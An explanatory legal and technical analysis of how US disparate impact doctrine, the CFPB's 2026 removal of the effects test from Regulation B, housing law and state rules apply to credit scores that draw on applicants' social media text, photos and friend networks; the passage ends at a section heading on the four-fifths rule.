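# Disparate impact law as a test for proxy discrimination in credit scores built on social media data

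## Social media data in credit scores and the disparate impact test

Under the disparate impact doctrine in US discrimination law, a lender can be liable for a neutral rule that turns away members of one race, sex or religion more often than others, even if the lender meant no harm. The lender is not liable if the rule serves a real business need that a less harmful rule could not serve as well. The doctrine is hard to apply to credit scores that draw on what applicants post online, the photographs they share and the people they know. This data can act as a proxy for race, sex or religion even when the model has no field for them. It is unclear whether a court or regulator applying the doctrine could detect these proxies, or how it should judge them.

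### Credit scores and alternative data

A credit score is a number that predicts how a person will handle a loan, such as how likely they are to repay it on time. This is roughly the definition in *What is a credit score?* by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer finance. Lenders use the score to decide whether to offer a mortgage, credit card or car loan, and at what interest rate.

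A conventional US score draws on the applicant's credit reports. In the widely used FICO score, according to the Federal Reserve's *Alternative Data* (2025), payment history carries 35 per cent of the weight and amounts owed 30 per cent. The length of the credit history accounts for another 15, and new credit and the mix of credit types for 10 each. Someone who has never borrowed has nothing to enter under these headings. The Federal Reserve puts the number of American adults without a score at about 32 million, of whom 7 million have no credit history at all and 25 million have a file too thin to score. (Older articles give a much larger figure for the first group. In June 2025 the CFPB corrected its method and roughly halved its original estimate, moving most of the difference into the group with a record but no score.)

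An alternative credit score adds information from outside the credit file. Some of it is financial, such as regular deposits, overdrafts and rent payments, and most of these items have a fairly obvious counterpart in a conventional score. The Federal Reserve's examples of nonfinancial information include the applicant's field of study, type of smartphone, location and social media posts. It warns that complex models built on such data may contain variables that predict repayment but have "no obvious nexus to creditworthiness". *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) classifies social media profiles as "fringe alternative data", along with shopping habits and web tracking.

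### Text, photographs and friends

Lenders may not discriminate based on protected attributes, which include race, sex and religion. A proxy is a neutral-looking feature that carries information about a protected attribute, and a social media profile contains many proxies. Joel Winston, a former Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official, told Bloomberg Law in *Value of Social Media Data Disputed In Assessing Consumers’ Creditworthiness* (2014) that Facebook could give a lender an applicant's race, gender, religion, sexual orientation, national origin, marital status and age.

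Text is the most familiar source of proxies. An applicant who posts about breaking the Ramadan fast is probably Muslim. If past borrowers who wrote such posts repaid slightly less often, for whatever reason, a scoring model can learn to lower the scores of applicants who use those words, even if it has no concept of religion.

Images can reveal protected traits more directly. A profile photograph may show skin colour, apparent sex, a turban or a cross, and a model trained to predict default from photographs could use any of these.

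Credit scores can also draw on the social graph, the network of a person's friends, followers or contacts. Friends tend to resemble each other in race and religion, so the graph can indicate these traits even though the applicant's own words and face may not reveal either. For example, if credit ratings differ between Black and white people overall, the average rating of an applicant's friends will tend to differ between Black and white applicants too. Two people with identical finances can therefore get different scores because of whom they know, which Hurley and Adebayo call "creditworthiness by association" in *Credit Scoring in the Era of Big Data*.

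The turban is a simple proxy because it carries the information alone. A complex proxy is a set of features that carries the information only in combination. For example, a person's taste in music, turns of phrase and home town may each reveal little about race but a good deal together. The proxy capacity of a feature or set of features is the extent to which someone could recover a protected attribute from it.

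Complex proxies matter more once a model processes raw text and pictures. Because a model can only do arithmetic on numbers, it first converts each sentence or face into a list of them, often several hundred long, called a learned representation or embedding. For a post, a typical model splits the text into words and word fragments and looks up a list of numbers for each. It then adjusts each list based on the surrounding words, so that "bank" gets different numbers in a post about fishing than in one about overdrafts, and combines the lists into one for the whole post. Photographs are processed in much the same way, starting from the colours of small patches. For a social graph, one common method gives each person a list and moves friends' lists closer together. The adjustable numbers inside the model usually start as random values. Training repeatedly makes small changes to them that reduce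 the model's errors at some task, such as predicting a missing word or who defaulted.

No engineer decides that the 212th number will stand for age or income. Training rewards only correct output, and many different lists of numbers produce the same output. Suppose the representation is a vector *z* and the last step of the score is a weighted sum, *w·z*. If both vectors are rotated by the same matrix *R*, every applicant keeps the same score, because (*Rw*)·(*Rz*) = *w·z*, but practically every number in every list changes. A single number therefore need not have any meaning. A trait like sex is usually spread across many numbers, and each number plays a part in many traits. Researchers can test whether the whole list reveals the trait, and they sometimes find a combination of numbers that tracks it. But a compliance officer who checks the inputs one by one for the one to remove will probably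 not find it.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The two most important federal statutes are the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which covers all credit, and the Fair Housing Act (FHA) of 1968, which covers mortgages and other home-secured loans. Regulation B implements ECOA.

Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected attribute, including through a proxy chosen for that purpose. For example, a lender engages in disparate treatment if it marks down applicants for photographs with headscarves in order to avoid Muslim borrowers, even if the application form doesn't ask about religion. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group and the lender cannot justify it, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. Regulation B called the test for disparate impact the "effects test".

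The disparate impact test has three steps. The first is to determine whether lenders using the score turn down or overcharge members of a protected group more often than others. Under the four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb, an approval rate below 80 per cent of the comparison group's indicates a disparity. If there is a disparity, the lender may defend the score as a business necessity by showing that it serves a legitimate need, which in lending is usually predicting credit risk. The lender still loses if there is a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice or model that meets the same need with a smaller disparity.

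A CFPB spokeswoman described much the same standard to Bloomberg Law in 2014, saying that a scoring model must meet a business need that "cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means. Under a federal rule in force since 21 July 2026, however, ECOA contains no effects test. Two lawsuits challenge that rule, and the test remains in housing law and in several states.

The test is useful for learned representations because its first step considers only outcomes, so nobody has to interpret the numbers. The second step is more problematic. In a country where wealth and past access to credit differ by race, a feature can predict default partly because it reveals race, and the lender can then cite the feature's accuracy as its justification. Much therefore depends on the third step, the search for a model that predicts about as well with a smaller gap in outcomes.

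### The first wave and the American retreat

Lenders took an interest in people's private lives long before the internet. The Nation's *How Companies Turn Your Facebook Activity Into a Credit Score* recounts that until the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, credit bureaus passed on whatever they could gather about a person, true or not, including claims about drinking and adultery. In the early 2010s several start-ups, including ZestFinance, whose motto was "All data is credit data", returned to using personal data on a far larger scale.

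Most accounts mention Lenddo, a company based in New York that worked mainly in emerging markets, starting with loans from its own capital in the Philippines and Colombia. It checked whether an applicant was friends on Facebook with someone who had repaid a Lenddo loan late, and CNNMoney's *Facebook Friends Could Change Your Credit Score* (2013) reported that a late-paying friend counted for more if the two interacted often. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, Lenddo got the data by asking applicants for their Facebook username and password. A Harvard student's case study, *It's all about who you know* (2016), describes a score from 0 to 1,000 and says that each borrower named a "Trusted Network" of at least three people, whose own scores fell if the borrower failed to pay. Lenddo later handed its loans to a third party and sold the score to other lenders, in more than 15 countries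 by 2016.

Kreditech, a German company, told CNNMoney that it used up to 8,000 data points per application, some of them from Facebook, eBay and Amazon accounts. It also watched how applicants filled in the form and deducted points if they typed entirely in capitals.

Facebook obtained a patent in August 2015 on authorising people through their social networks. Fortune (2015) reported that it had bought the underlying portfolio in 2010 from Friendster, an earlier social network, for $40 million. Most of the patent concerns spam and access to online content, but one passage describes a lender that averages the credit ratings of people in the applicant's network and rejects the application if the average falls below a minimum. The same passage appears in a later application, Google Patents' *Authorization and Authentication Based on an Individual's Social Network* (2016), which has the same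 title. The average includes only people whom the applicant can reach through "authorized nodes", a chain of acquaintances that does not run through anyone too close to a blocked member. The applicant's own repayment record plays no part in this initial screening. The method judges creditworthiness almost purely by association, but there is no sign that Facebook ever used it.

Mainstream American lenders had avoided social media data. "This is not prevalent", a banking lawyer told Bloomberg Law in January 2014, and a spokesman for the company behind the FICO score listed reasons for doubt: not everyone is on Facebook, people can make things up there, and nobody has a way to correct errors. In November 2015, all three big credit bureaus told WGBH (2015), a Boston broadcaster, that they did not use social media for consumer scores.

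By February 2016 the start-ups were also giving up on social media data. Lorenzetti (2016), in *Lenders Are Dropping Plans to Judge You by Your Facebook Friends*, gives two causes. Facebook had restricted the data it shared with outside companies in May 2015, and the FTC had hinted that it might regulate a social network as a consumer-reporting agency if its data fed into loan decisions. Some also doubted that the data predicted anything. The chief executive of Kabbage, an online lender, said of applicants' social circles that "we haven't seen that as very valuable", a remark that deBanked's *No, Social Media isn’t the New Credit Score* quoted approvingly. Rieke, in *Don’t let the hype over “social media scores” distract you*, went further and called such scores "pretty much a myth" in the United States. That seems closer to the truth than the headlines of the time, since few American lenders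 had ever adopted them.

### Who uses such data now

The use of social media data in US consumer lending is undocumented and probably rare. The Federal Reserve's 2025 article lists social media posts as a type of alternative data but does not count the lenders that use them, and it describes financial data as more promising. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Alternative Data* (2026) reprinted the article in October, and the editors added that "many lenders are exploring" alternative data, which also includes rent and bank records. In the most direct claim of current use, legal scholar Lindsay Sain Jones said in UGA Terry College of Business' *How social media posts could affect credit scores* that some companies include LinkedIn and Facebook profiles in their credit models, but she did not name the companies.

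One obstacle to using social media data in credit scores is access. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, forbids developers to use data from its platform to decide eligibility for credit. It also forbids them to collect users' login credentials, which rules out Lenddo's old method. These terms bind only the developers who accept them and do not cover data from other networks.

Affirm, which Knowledge at Wharton once named with Lenddo among the lenders using social network data, now runs a transformer-based underwriting model at US checkouts. PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026) reported that the model approves some people whom the older models declined, including people with no FICO score. A transformer is the type of model behind most current text systems. Affirm's use of one suggests that the technical step from analyzing bank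 records to analyzing text is now short, though it is no evidence that Affirm looks at anyone's posts.

The practice is easier to find outside the United States, though much of it relies on phone data. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) describes non-traditional data as widespread in African credit scoring, partly because credit bureaus there cover so few people. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026) records the launch of a Kenyan score that combines credit bureau data with phone metadata and text message logs. Branch, a mobile lender, was already using call logs and contact lists, which are also a form of social graph, when Fortune wrote about it in December 2015. SEON, a fraud-prevention company, offers lenders signals from applicants' social profiles in *Social Signals in Identity Verification*. Because that document is marketing, it is better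 evidence that such data is for sale than that lenders use it.

The European Union's 2023 consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, does not accept social networks as an external source for checking whether a consumer can repay, according to the official summary in the European Parliament's *Consumer credits* (2023). A further provision, in the copy of the directive at Lawplayer, bars creditors from processing personal data from social networks in credit databases. The directive does not cover home loans or credit above 100,000 euros. Where it applies, it restricts which data creditors can use, whereas the American test requires a justification only after a disparity is found.

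### A hypothetical lender

No American lender has published how such a score works, so the calculations here use an invented one. Suppose a lender scores 10,000 applicants, 2,000 of them Black and 8,000 white. For each applicant, it has bank data (deposits, balances and overdrafts) and the text, friend network and photo from a social media profile. A multimodal model, which processes several kinds of input together, turns the text, network and photo into learned representations, combines them with the bank data and estimates the applicant's probability of default. The lender approves everyone whose estimate falls below a fixed cutoff.

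The model has no field for race, and nobody at the lender wants it to use race. The split into 2,000 and 8,000 is an assumption. A real lender would often not know the split.

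## What statutes, court decisions and agency rules say

Neither ECOA nor the FHA mentions disparate impact. The doctrine comes from employment law, and courts and regulators carried it over to credit by analogy. Much of the law a judge would apply to a score built on Facebook data therefore comes from cases about employers' aptitude tests, such as *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* and *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*.

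### From hiring to lending

*Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) concerned a power station in North Carolina. Until 1965 the company employed Black workers only in its labour department, where the highest wage was below the lowest wage elsewhere in the plant. On the day in July 1965 when Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal ban on employment discrimination, took effect, the company began to require new applicants for the other departments to pass two general aptitude tests as well as hold a high school diploma. It had never checked whether either requirement predicted how well people did the work. In the 1960 census, 34 per cent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men. The Supreme Court unanimously held the requirements unlawful, whatever the company had intended. Chief Justice Burger wrote that a requirement that shuts out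 Black workers must have "a manifest relationship to the employment in question", and that the employer has to show it.

The company's rule did not consider race, but the diploma worked as a proxy for it because segregated schooling had made having a diploma correlate with race.

In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a North Carolina paper mill defended its employment tests with a study it had commissioned shortly before trial, which compared employees' test scores with their supervisors' rankings. The Supreme Court found the study inadequate. The scores matched the rankings in only some jobs, and it was unclear what the supervisors had been judging. The sample also contained only experienced white workers, although the mill gave the tests to new applicants, many of whom were neither. (Credit models have a similar gap, because a lender observes repayment only among the people it approved.)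 The Court added that even if a test is valid, the plaintiff can still win by showing that another selection method would serve the employer "without a similarly undesirable racial effect", which is the origin of the search for less discriminatory alternatives.

Congress passed ECOA in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex and marital status, and re-enacted it in 1976 to add race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds. The Senate report on the 1976 bill described courts and agencies as "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and named *Griggs* and *Albemarle* as guides. In January 1977 the Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote the regulations under ECOA, added a footnote to Regulation B stating that Congress had intended an "effects test" for judging creditworthiness. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the rule that removed the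 test, states that the Board relied only on the committee reports.

In 1994 the Justice Department, the Department of Housing and Urban Development and the banking regulators issued a joint policy statement that accepted disparate impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). One of its examples was a lender's policy of making no home loans below $60,000, which may disproportionately exclude minority applicants because of their incomes or the price of houses where they live. Federal agencies held this view until 2026, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026). The center is an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs in one of the suits against the CFPB's new rule.

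The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate impact claims. It ruled five to four in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act does, but it set limits on those claims that matter a good deal for proxies.

### Naming the practice and showing that it caused the gap

A plaintiff must show more than unequal approval rates. The Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact doctrine into Title VII, requires an employee to show that "each particular challenged employment practice" causes a disparate impact. As an exception, a court may treat a decision as one practice if its elements "are not capable of separation for analysis". The 1991 Act changed only employment law, but Regulation B's commentary used to refer to it for the burdens of proof, and a plaintiff in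 a credit case would probably invoke the exception.

The plaintiff could challenge the hypothetical lender's whole score, its use of social media data, or a single input such as the friend network. The plaintiff could also argue that the exception for inseparable elements covers a multimodal model, because the numbers inside a learned representation are hard to separate. The lender could reasonably reply that the inputs can be separated, since it can retrain the model without photographs and count how many decisions change.

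Retraining can mislead, though, when several inputs carry the same information. Suppose the lender approves 1,000 of its 2,000 Black applicants (50 per cent) and 5,600 of its 8,000 white applicants (70 per cent), a gap of 20 percentage points. Retraining the model without photographs narrows the gap to 19 points, and retraining it without text narrows it to 18. Removing both narrows it to 8. The two inputs appear to account for 3 points when tested separately but account for 12 together, because the model can use either in place of the other. A plaintiff could fairly argue that the combination causes this disparity and that the exception should apply. No court seems to have decided the point in a credit case.

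The lender might also defend a biased input by pointing to a balanced overall result. *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) limits that defence. Connecticut gave candidates for promotion a written exam that 54 per cent of Black candidates and 80 per cent of white candidates passed, then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white candidates. The Supreme Court held that the final figures did not excuse the exam. But failing the exam eliminated a candidate, while a bad photograph only lowers a credit score that good bank data can raise again. A lender would therefore argue that *Teal* applies to pass-fail requirements and not to individual inputs to a score.

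Causation is the bigger obstacle. In *Inclusive Communities*, a Dallas nonprofit alleged that a Texas agency steered tax credits for low-income housing towards Black neighbourhoods. The agency had approved credits for 49.7 per cent of proposed units in areas where fewer than a tenth of residents were white, and for 37.4 per cent where more than nine tenths were. Justice Kennedy's majority opinion allowed disparate impact claims but imposed a "robust causality requirement" to protect defendants from liability for "racial disparities they did not create". The nonprofit lost when the case returned to the trial court, largely because it had not identified a specific policy distinct from the agency's general discretion.

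Appeals courts have since disagreed about what counts as creating a disparity. In *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park* (2018), a Virginia landlord required every adult tenant to provide proof of legal residence. The Fourth Circuit found sufficient causation because Latinos were about ten times as likely as others to be unable to provide it. In *Inclusive Communities Project v. Lincoln Property* (2019), landlords near Dallas refused tenants with housing vouchers, most of whom were Black. The Fifth Circuit threw the case out, partly because the landlords' policy had not caused Black residents to be the largest group of voucher holders.

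If a score based on a social graph rates Black applicants lower because their friends have lower credit ratings, a plaintiff under the Virginia decision needs to show only that the lender's rule causes Black applicants to be refused more often. Under the Texas decision, the lender can answer that it had no part in the friends' ratings. Almost every proxy relies on a difference that existed before the lender used it, so the Fifth Circuit's approach would defeat most proxy claims if courts extended it to credit.

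### What a lender must show to justify a score

In credit, a "manifest relationship" has mostly meant a demonstrable link to repayment. Regulation B's old commentary gave the example of requiring a minimum income for an overdraft line. This may exclude women and minority applicants at a higher rate than others, but it is probably lawful if income is demonstrably related to creditworthiness for that amount of credit. The 1994 statement added that the justification must be manifest and not "hypothetical or speculative", and allowed lenders to cite cost and profitability.

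The law is less clear on whether correlation alone is enough. On a generous reading, any feature that improves prediction on new data has the required relationship, even if nobody can explain why. On a stricter reading, the lender must explain how the feature is connected to repayment, which is easy for overdrafts and hard for musical taste. *Griggs* doesn't settle the question, because the power company had no evidence of either kind. *Albemarle* does require evidence from the right population, so a lender in Ohio could hardly justify a score with Lenddo's results from the Philippines. Regulation B separately makes each creditor responsible for validating its scoring system on its own data.

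Validation was not a complete defence under the old rules. The commentary stated that neutral factors in a statistically sound scoring system could still be challenged under the effects test. The CFPB deleted that sentence in 2026.

HUD's 2019 proposal for housing cases would have favoured lenders much more. A defendant could have won by listing its model's inputs and showing that none was a substitute or "close proxy" for a protected attribute and that the model predicted credit risk. A complex proxy that combines many inputs would easily pass that check, because each input alone carries little information about the protected attribute. HUD did not adopt the defence in that form.

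The practice the plaintiff challenges also affects what the lender must justify. A lender defending the whole score can point to its overall accuracy, most of which may come from bank data. If the plaintiff challenges only the use of photographs, the lender has to show what they add to that accuracy, and evidence that deposits predict repayment is irrelevant.

### Who must prove that a better model exists

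*Albemarle* required the plaintiff to prove that a less disparate practice would serve the employer as well. The 1991 Act kept that burden on the plaintiff and added the condition that the employer refuses to adopt the alternative. *Inclusive Communities* follows the same order of proof for housing, and *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the usual order in lending too. Regulation B's old commentary did not specify who had the burden of proving such an alternative.

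Who bears the burden matters because the lender has the model, the training data and the repayment records. A plaintiff who must produce an alternative model has to obtain all of these through litigation and then pay someone to build it.

The burden of proving business necessity under ECOA is also uncertain. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court required employers only to produce some evidence of a justification and left plaintiffs to disprove it. The 1991 Act reversed this rule for Title VII. But in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Court held that *Wards Cove* still governed age discrimination claims because Congress had amended only Title VII. The 1991 Act did not amend ECOA either. Now that the commentary referring to that Act is gone, a lender has a better argument for the lighter burden, even in a court that accepts disparate impact claims under ECOA.

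### The rule of April 2026

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published the rule that removed the effects test from Regulation B (91 Fed. Reg. 21,620). The agency had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as it had proposed it in November 2025. The amended commentary permits practices that are neutral on their face, except for criteria that work as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics.

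The exception covers a lender that tries to avoid Muslim borrowers by marking down applicants who wear headscarves. It does not cover the hypothetical lender, whose model learned a proxy for race in training because it helped to predict default, without anyone choosing it. The exception requires intent, so it does not apply however much information about race the representation contains or however many applicants it excludes.

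A harder case is a lender that tests its model, learns that the friend network acts largely as a stand-in for race, and keeps it because it is profitable. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory purpose requires acting "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. If courts read the 2026 exception the same way, a lender that knowingly tolerates a proxy would also escape liability. A plaintiff could still offer the lender's knowledge as evidence of a hidden discriminatory purpose. The CFPB declined industry commenters' request to declare that statistical imbalances alone cannot prove disparate treatment, leaving that question to the courts.

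Another sentence in the commentary fits learned representations badly, because they can contain religion without any variable called religion. Credit scoring systems may not use any protected attribute except age as a variable, and the commentary adds that these systems generally treat applicants objectively, with the danger arising when staff also use discretion. That made sense for a scorecard with a dozen named items.

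The exception also covers proxies meant to *advantage* a group. A lender that picks the less disparate of two equally accurate models has, in a sense, considered race in its choice. Such a lender has some reason to worry, because the CFPB argues in its explanation of the rule that disparate impact liability pushes creditors into racial balancing that may violate the Constitution. Opponents replied that the agency had cited no example of a lender doing this, and that applicants for credit don't compete for a fixed number of places. Choosing between two neutral models is also very different from giving applicants different cutoffs by race, but the rule doesn't specify where the boundary between permitted and prohibited choices lies.

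It is also unclear how freely lenders may look for disparities. Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that creditors could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance. The CFPB answered that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over the other laws involved, but it did not forbid the practice. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the CFPB signalled that creditors could continue, which is a generous reading of its answer.

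### The argument over "on the basis of"

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids creditors to discriminate against applicants "on the basis of" race, sex and the other listed attributes. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court held that an antidiscrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to "the consequences of actions" as well as the actor's state of mind, and when that reading fits the law's purpose. The dispute is whether ECOA's wording meets that standard.

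The CFPB compares ECOA with laws that clearly allow disparate impact claims. The FHA's section on sales and rentals forbids a seller to refuse someone a home or "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling, and Title VII and the age discrimination statute refer to acts that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee. ECOA has no such phrase. In *Smith*, the justices agreed that a neighbouring clause of the age statute, which simply bans discrimination and lacks those words, did not support disparate impact claims.

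Consumer groups answer that the Supreme Court in *Griggs* condemned barriers that "discriminate on the basis of" race, and that Congress used the same words in ECOA three years later. The shared wording is only suggestive because, as the CFPB points out, the Court used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably, and the Title VII clause at issue also contained the words about adverse effects.

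Their better argument concerns section 805 of the FHA, which covers mortgage lending. It bans discrimination "because of" race and the other attributes and, like ECOA, has no phrase about effects, but the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that it supports disparate impact claims. The CFPB replies that the Court relied on context, in particular an exemption in the same section that lets property appraisers consider factors other than race. Appraisers would not need that exemption if the law punished only intentional discrimination. ECOA's exemptions, by contrast, excuse only conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as asking about marital status. The distinction is real, but it depends heavily on the appraisers' exemption, which the CFPB concedes in a footnote Congress added well after it first enacted section 805.

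The parties also disagree about punitive damages. Under ECOA, courts setting them must consider how far the creditor's violation "was intentional", which seems to imply that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB reads that phrase as distinguishing degrees of intent, from reckless to deliberate.

Congress re-enacted the whole statute in 1976, so the Senate report accompanied the law now in force, though some supporters of the rule object that the report came two years after Congress wrote the key words. The CFPB's main reply is that a committee report cannot supply what the text lacks. The present Supreme Court is likely to be receptive to that argument, since most of the five-justice majority in *Inclusive Communities* has left. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a blog on consumer finance law, expects the question to reach the Court and thinks the justices may well side with the CFPB.

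### Private suits and the challenges to the rule

The CFPB's reading does not bind the courts. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' reasonable interpretations of ambiguous statutes. An applicant can therefore still sue under ECOA, argue disparate impact and ask the judge to reject the new Regulation B. But the judge owes no deference to the 1977 reading either. Consumer groups argue that an interpretation issued so soon after enactment deserves particular weight. The CFPB stresses a different part of *Loper Bright*, where the Court said that a statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacted it.

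Plaintiffs have limited appellate precedent to rely on. By the CFPB's count, two appeals courts have accepted disparate impact claims under ECOA, and two have assumed without deciding that ECOA allows them. The Ninth Circuit accepted them in *Miller v. American Express* (1982), after the company cancelled a widow's supplementary card when her husband died. The Fifth Circuit did so in 1987, but the Supreme Court later vacated that decision on other grounds. Neither court analysed the statute's wording at any length. Husch Blackwell counts differently and describes the D.C. Circuit as having expressly declined to take a position, but it also finds no clear modern ruling either way.

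A private plaintiff may also face a good-faith defence. ECOA protects a creditor that acts in good faith in conformity with an official rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender that adopted a social media score after July 2026 could try this defence, but it might fail because the new rule only stops forbidding unintended disparities and contains no instruction for lenders to follow. Evidence is another problem, because the adverse action notice gives a rejected applicant reasons for the refusal but no approval rates by group. Without an agency to demand that data, few individuals could afford to reconstruct it.

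Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and other plaintiffs filed one, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), in federal court in Washington in May (No. 1:26-cv-01820). The other plaintiffs include Rise Economy, an advocacy group, and BLDS and SolasAI, two firms that test lending models for disparities. The plaintiffs argue that the rule conflicts with ECOA and that the CFPB broke the procedures for making it. They did not ask Judge Beryl Howell to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect on schedule. Both sides are seeking judgment on the written record. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the last brief is due on 12 January 2027, so a decision before then is unlikely.

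The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the other suit in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. Rouzer (2026) reports for NCLC, in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, that it challenges the end of disparate impact liability and two other changes to Regulation B. An appeal in the Washington case would go to the D.C. Circuit, which noted in 2006 that ECOA lacks effects language. An appeal in the Massachusetts case would go to the First Circuit, which is not among the four appeals courts on the CFPB's list, so the two courts could rule differently.

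### Housing law and federal enforcement

Home loans are in a different position because the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that the FHA allows disparate impact claims. The FHA covers loans secured by a home and loans to improve or maintain one. In January 2026 HUD proposed to repeal its disparate impact regulation, but an agency cannot repeal the Court's interpretation of the statute. Without the regulation, plaintiffs would have to rely on *Inclusive Communities* and later decisions, which conflict on causation. The FHA also protects fewer attributes than ECOA. They include race, sex, religion, national origin, disability and family status, but not age or marital status. A mortgage applicant whose posts reveal her age can therefore bring a federal disparate impact claim based on age only if ECOA allows it.

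Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing such cases. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, made it US policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". In August, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the FTC, which shares responsibility for credit discrimination by nonbank lenders, has stopped enforcing disparate impact claims. The underlying law is intact, but for now private plaintiffs would have to bring any federal claim against a mortgage lender's social media score.

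### States that keep the test

States have their own credit discrimination laws, and federal regulators do not control how state courts read them. The National Consumer Law Center finds such laws in every state except Mississippi and lists those in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as strong. Not every state law includes an effects test. New York's Department of Financial Services has reminded lenders by letter that credit decisions with a disparate impact may violate the state's fair lending statute. The Massachusetts attorney general settled with a student lender in 2025 over an algorithmic underwriting model. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026.

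New Jersey has the most detailed rule. Its Division on Civil Rights adopted the disparate impact rule on 15 December 2025, and it covers home lending, employment, housing, public accommodations and contracting. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes the rule from the lenders' trade group's complaint, which is a hostile account. According to the association, plaintiffs may use national or census figures in place of the lender's own applicant data and need not show that the disparity is large or statistically significant. State officials have said that the rule's provisions on automated decision tools apply to lending. In housing and home lending, the business must prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists.

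Of these provisions, the last would most change a dispute over a learned representation. A New Jersey mortgage lender would have to search for a better model itself, or at least be able to explain why its search found none. Federal law lets the lender wait for the plaintiff to build one.

The association sued on 3 September 2026, arguing that the rule forces lenders to make race-conscious decisions that violate the equal protection guarantee and that federal law overrides it. No judge had ruled when Romero reported the filing the next day. The claim that federal law overrides the rule is harder to make under ECOA, which preserves state credit discrimination laws unless they are inconsistent with it. The constitutional claim is a greater threat to disparate impact law in general, because a court that accepted it would struggle to justify leaving the other states' effects tests in place.

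### Unfair-practices law as a substitute

Some regulators and scholars have proposed avoiding the dispute by relying on the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, which doesn't depend on any list of protected attributes. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC first applied this standard to discrimination in its 2022 case against the car dealer Passport. The CFPB tried to do the same for lenders by amending its examination manual, but a federal court vacated the change in 2023, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025.

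Gillis and colleagues argue that unfairness is a separate test from disparate impact. If a score uses a social graph, an applicant who doesn't know that her friends' debts count against her cannot reasonably avoid the harm, and dropping her friends would be a lot to ask even if she did know. That part of the test favours her. But the lender can point to the score's benefits, perhaps including loans to people with no credit file, and a court would weigh these against the injury. Unfairness has no separate step for less discriminatory alternatives, so a score that would fail the disparate impact test could pass this one if its benefits were large enough.

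The ban on deception may be more useful than disparate impact law in some cases. If a lender collects an applicant's contacts to "verify identity" and then uses them in a credit score, the applicant has a complaint that doesn't require statistics about race. But the ban does nothing about a lender that discloses everything.

State law is again the more likely route, because federal agencies are unwilling to use either approach against unintended discrimination. All fifty states have statutes against unfair or deceptive practices, and most let consumers sue, but Gillis and colleagues note that seven exempt most lenders. Whether these statutes cover discriminatory effects is mostly untested.

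### Where a disparate impact claim remains available

The table shows the law as of early December 2026 on claims that a social media feature has an unjustified disparate impact by race, sex or religion. ECOA still allows claims of intentional discrimination everywhere.

| Jurisdiction | Mortgages and other home-secured loans | Credit cards, car loans and personal loans |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law, in every state | Yes, under the FHA | Only if a court rejects the CFPB's reading of ECOA |
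| New York, Massachusetts, California | Yes, under the FHA and state law | Yes, under state law |
| New Jersey | Yes, under the FHA and the state's 2025 rule, which lenders are challenging | Probably, under the state's general discrimination statute |
| Illinois | Yes, under the FHA and probably state law | Probably, under state law |
| Maryland | Yes, under the FHA and the state's 2026 housing law | Uncertain; the 2026 law concerns housing |
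| States with no effects test of their own | Yes, under the FHA | Only if a court rejects the CFPB's reading of ECOA |

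## What the four-fifths rule measures

Disparities in approvals are usually measured by the adverse impact ratio, one group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. The four-fifths rule flags a ratio below 0.80. Its appeal is largely that it is quick to apply and requires only a list of decisions and the applicants' race. But federal agencies wrote the rule for hiring, and a lender's result can depend as much on how many applicants it approves as on how its model scores them.

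### A screening rule for employers

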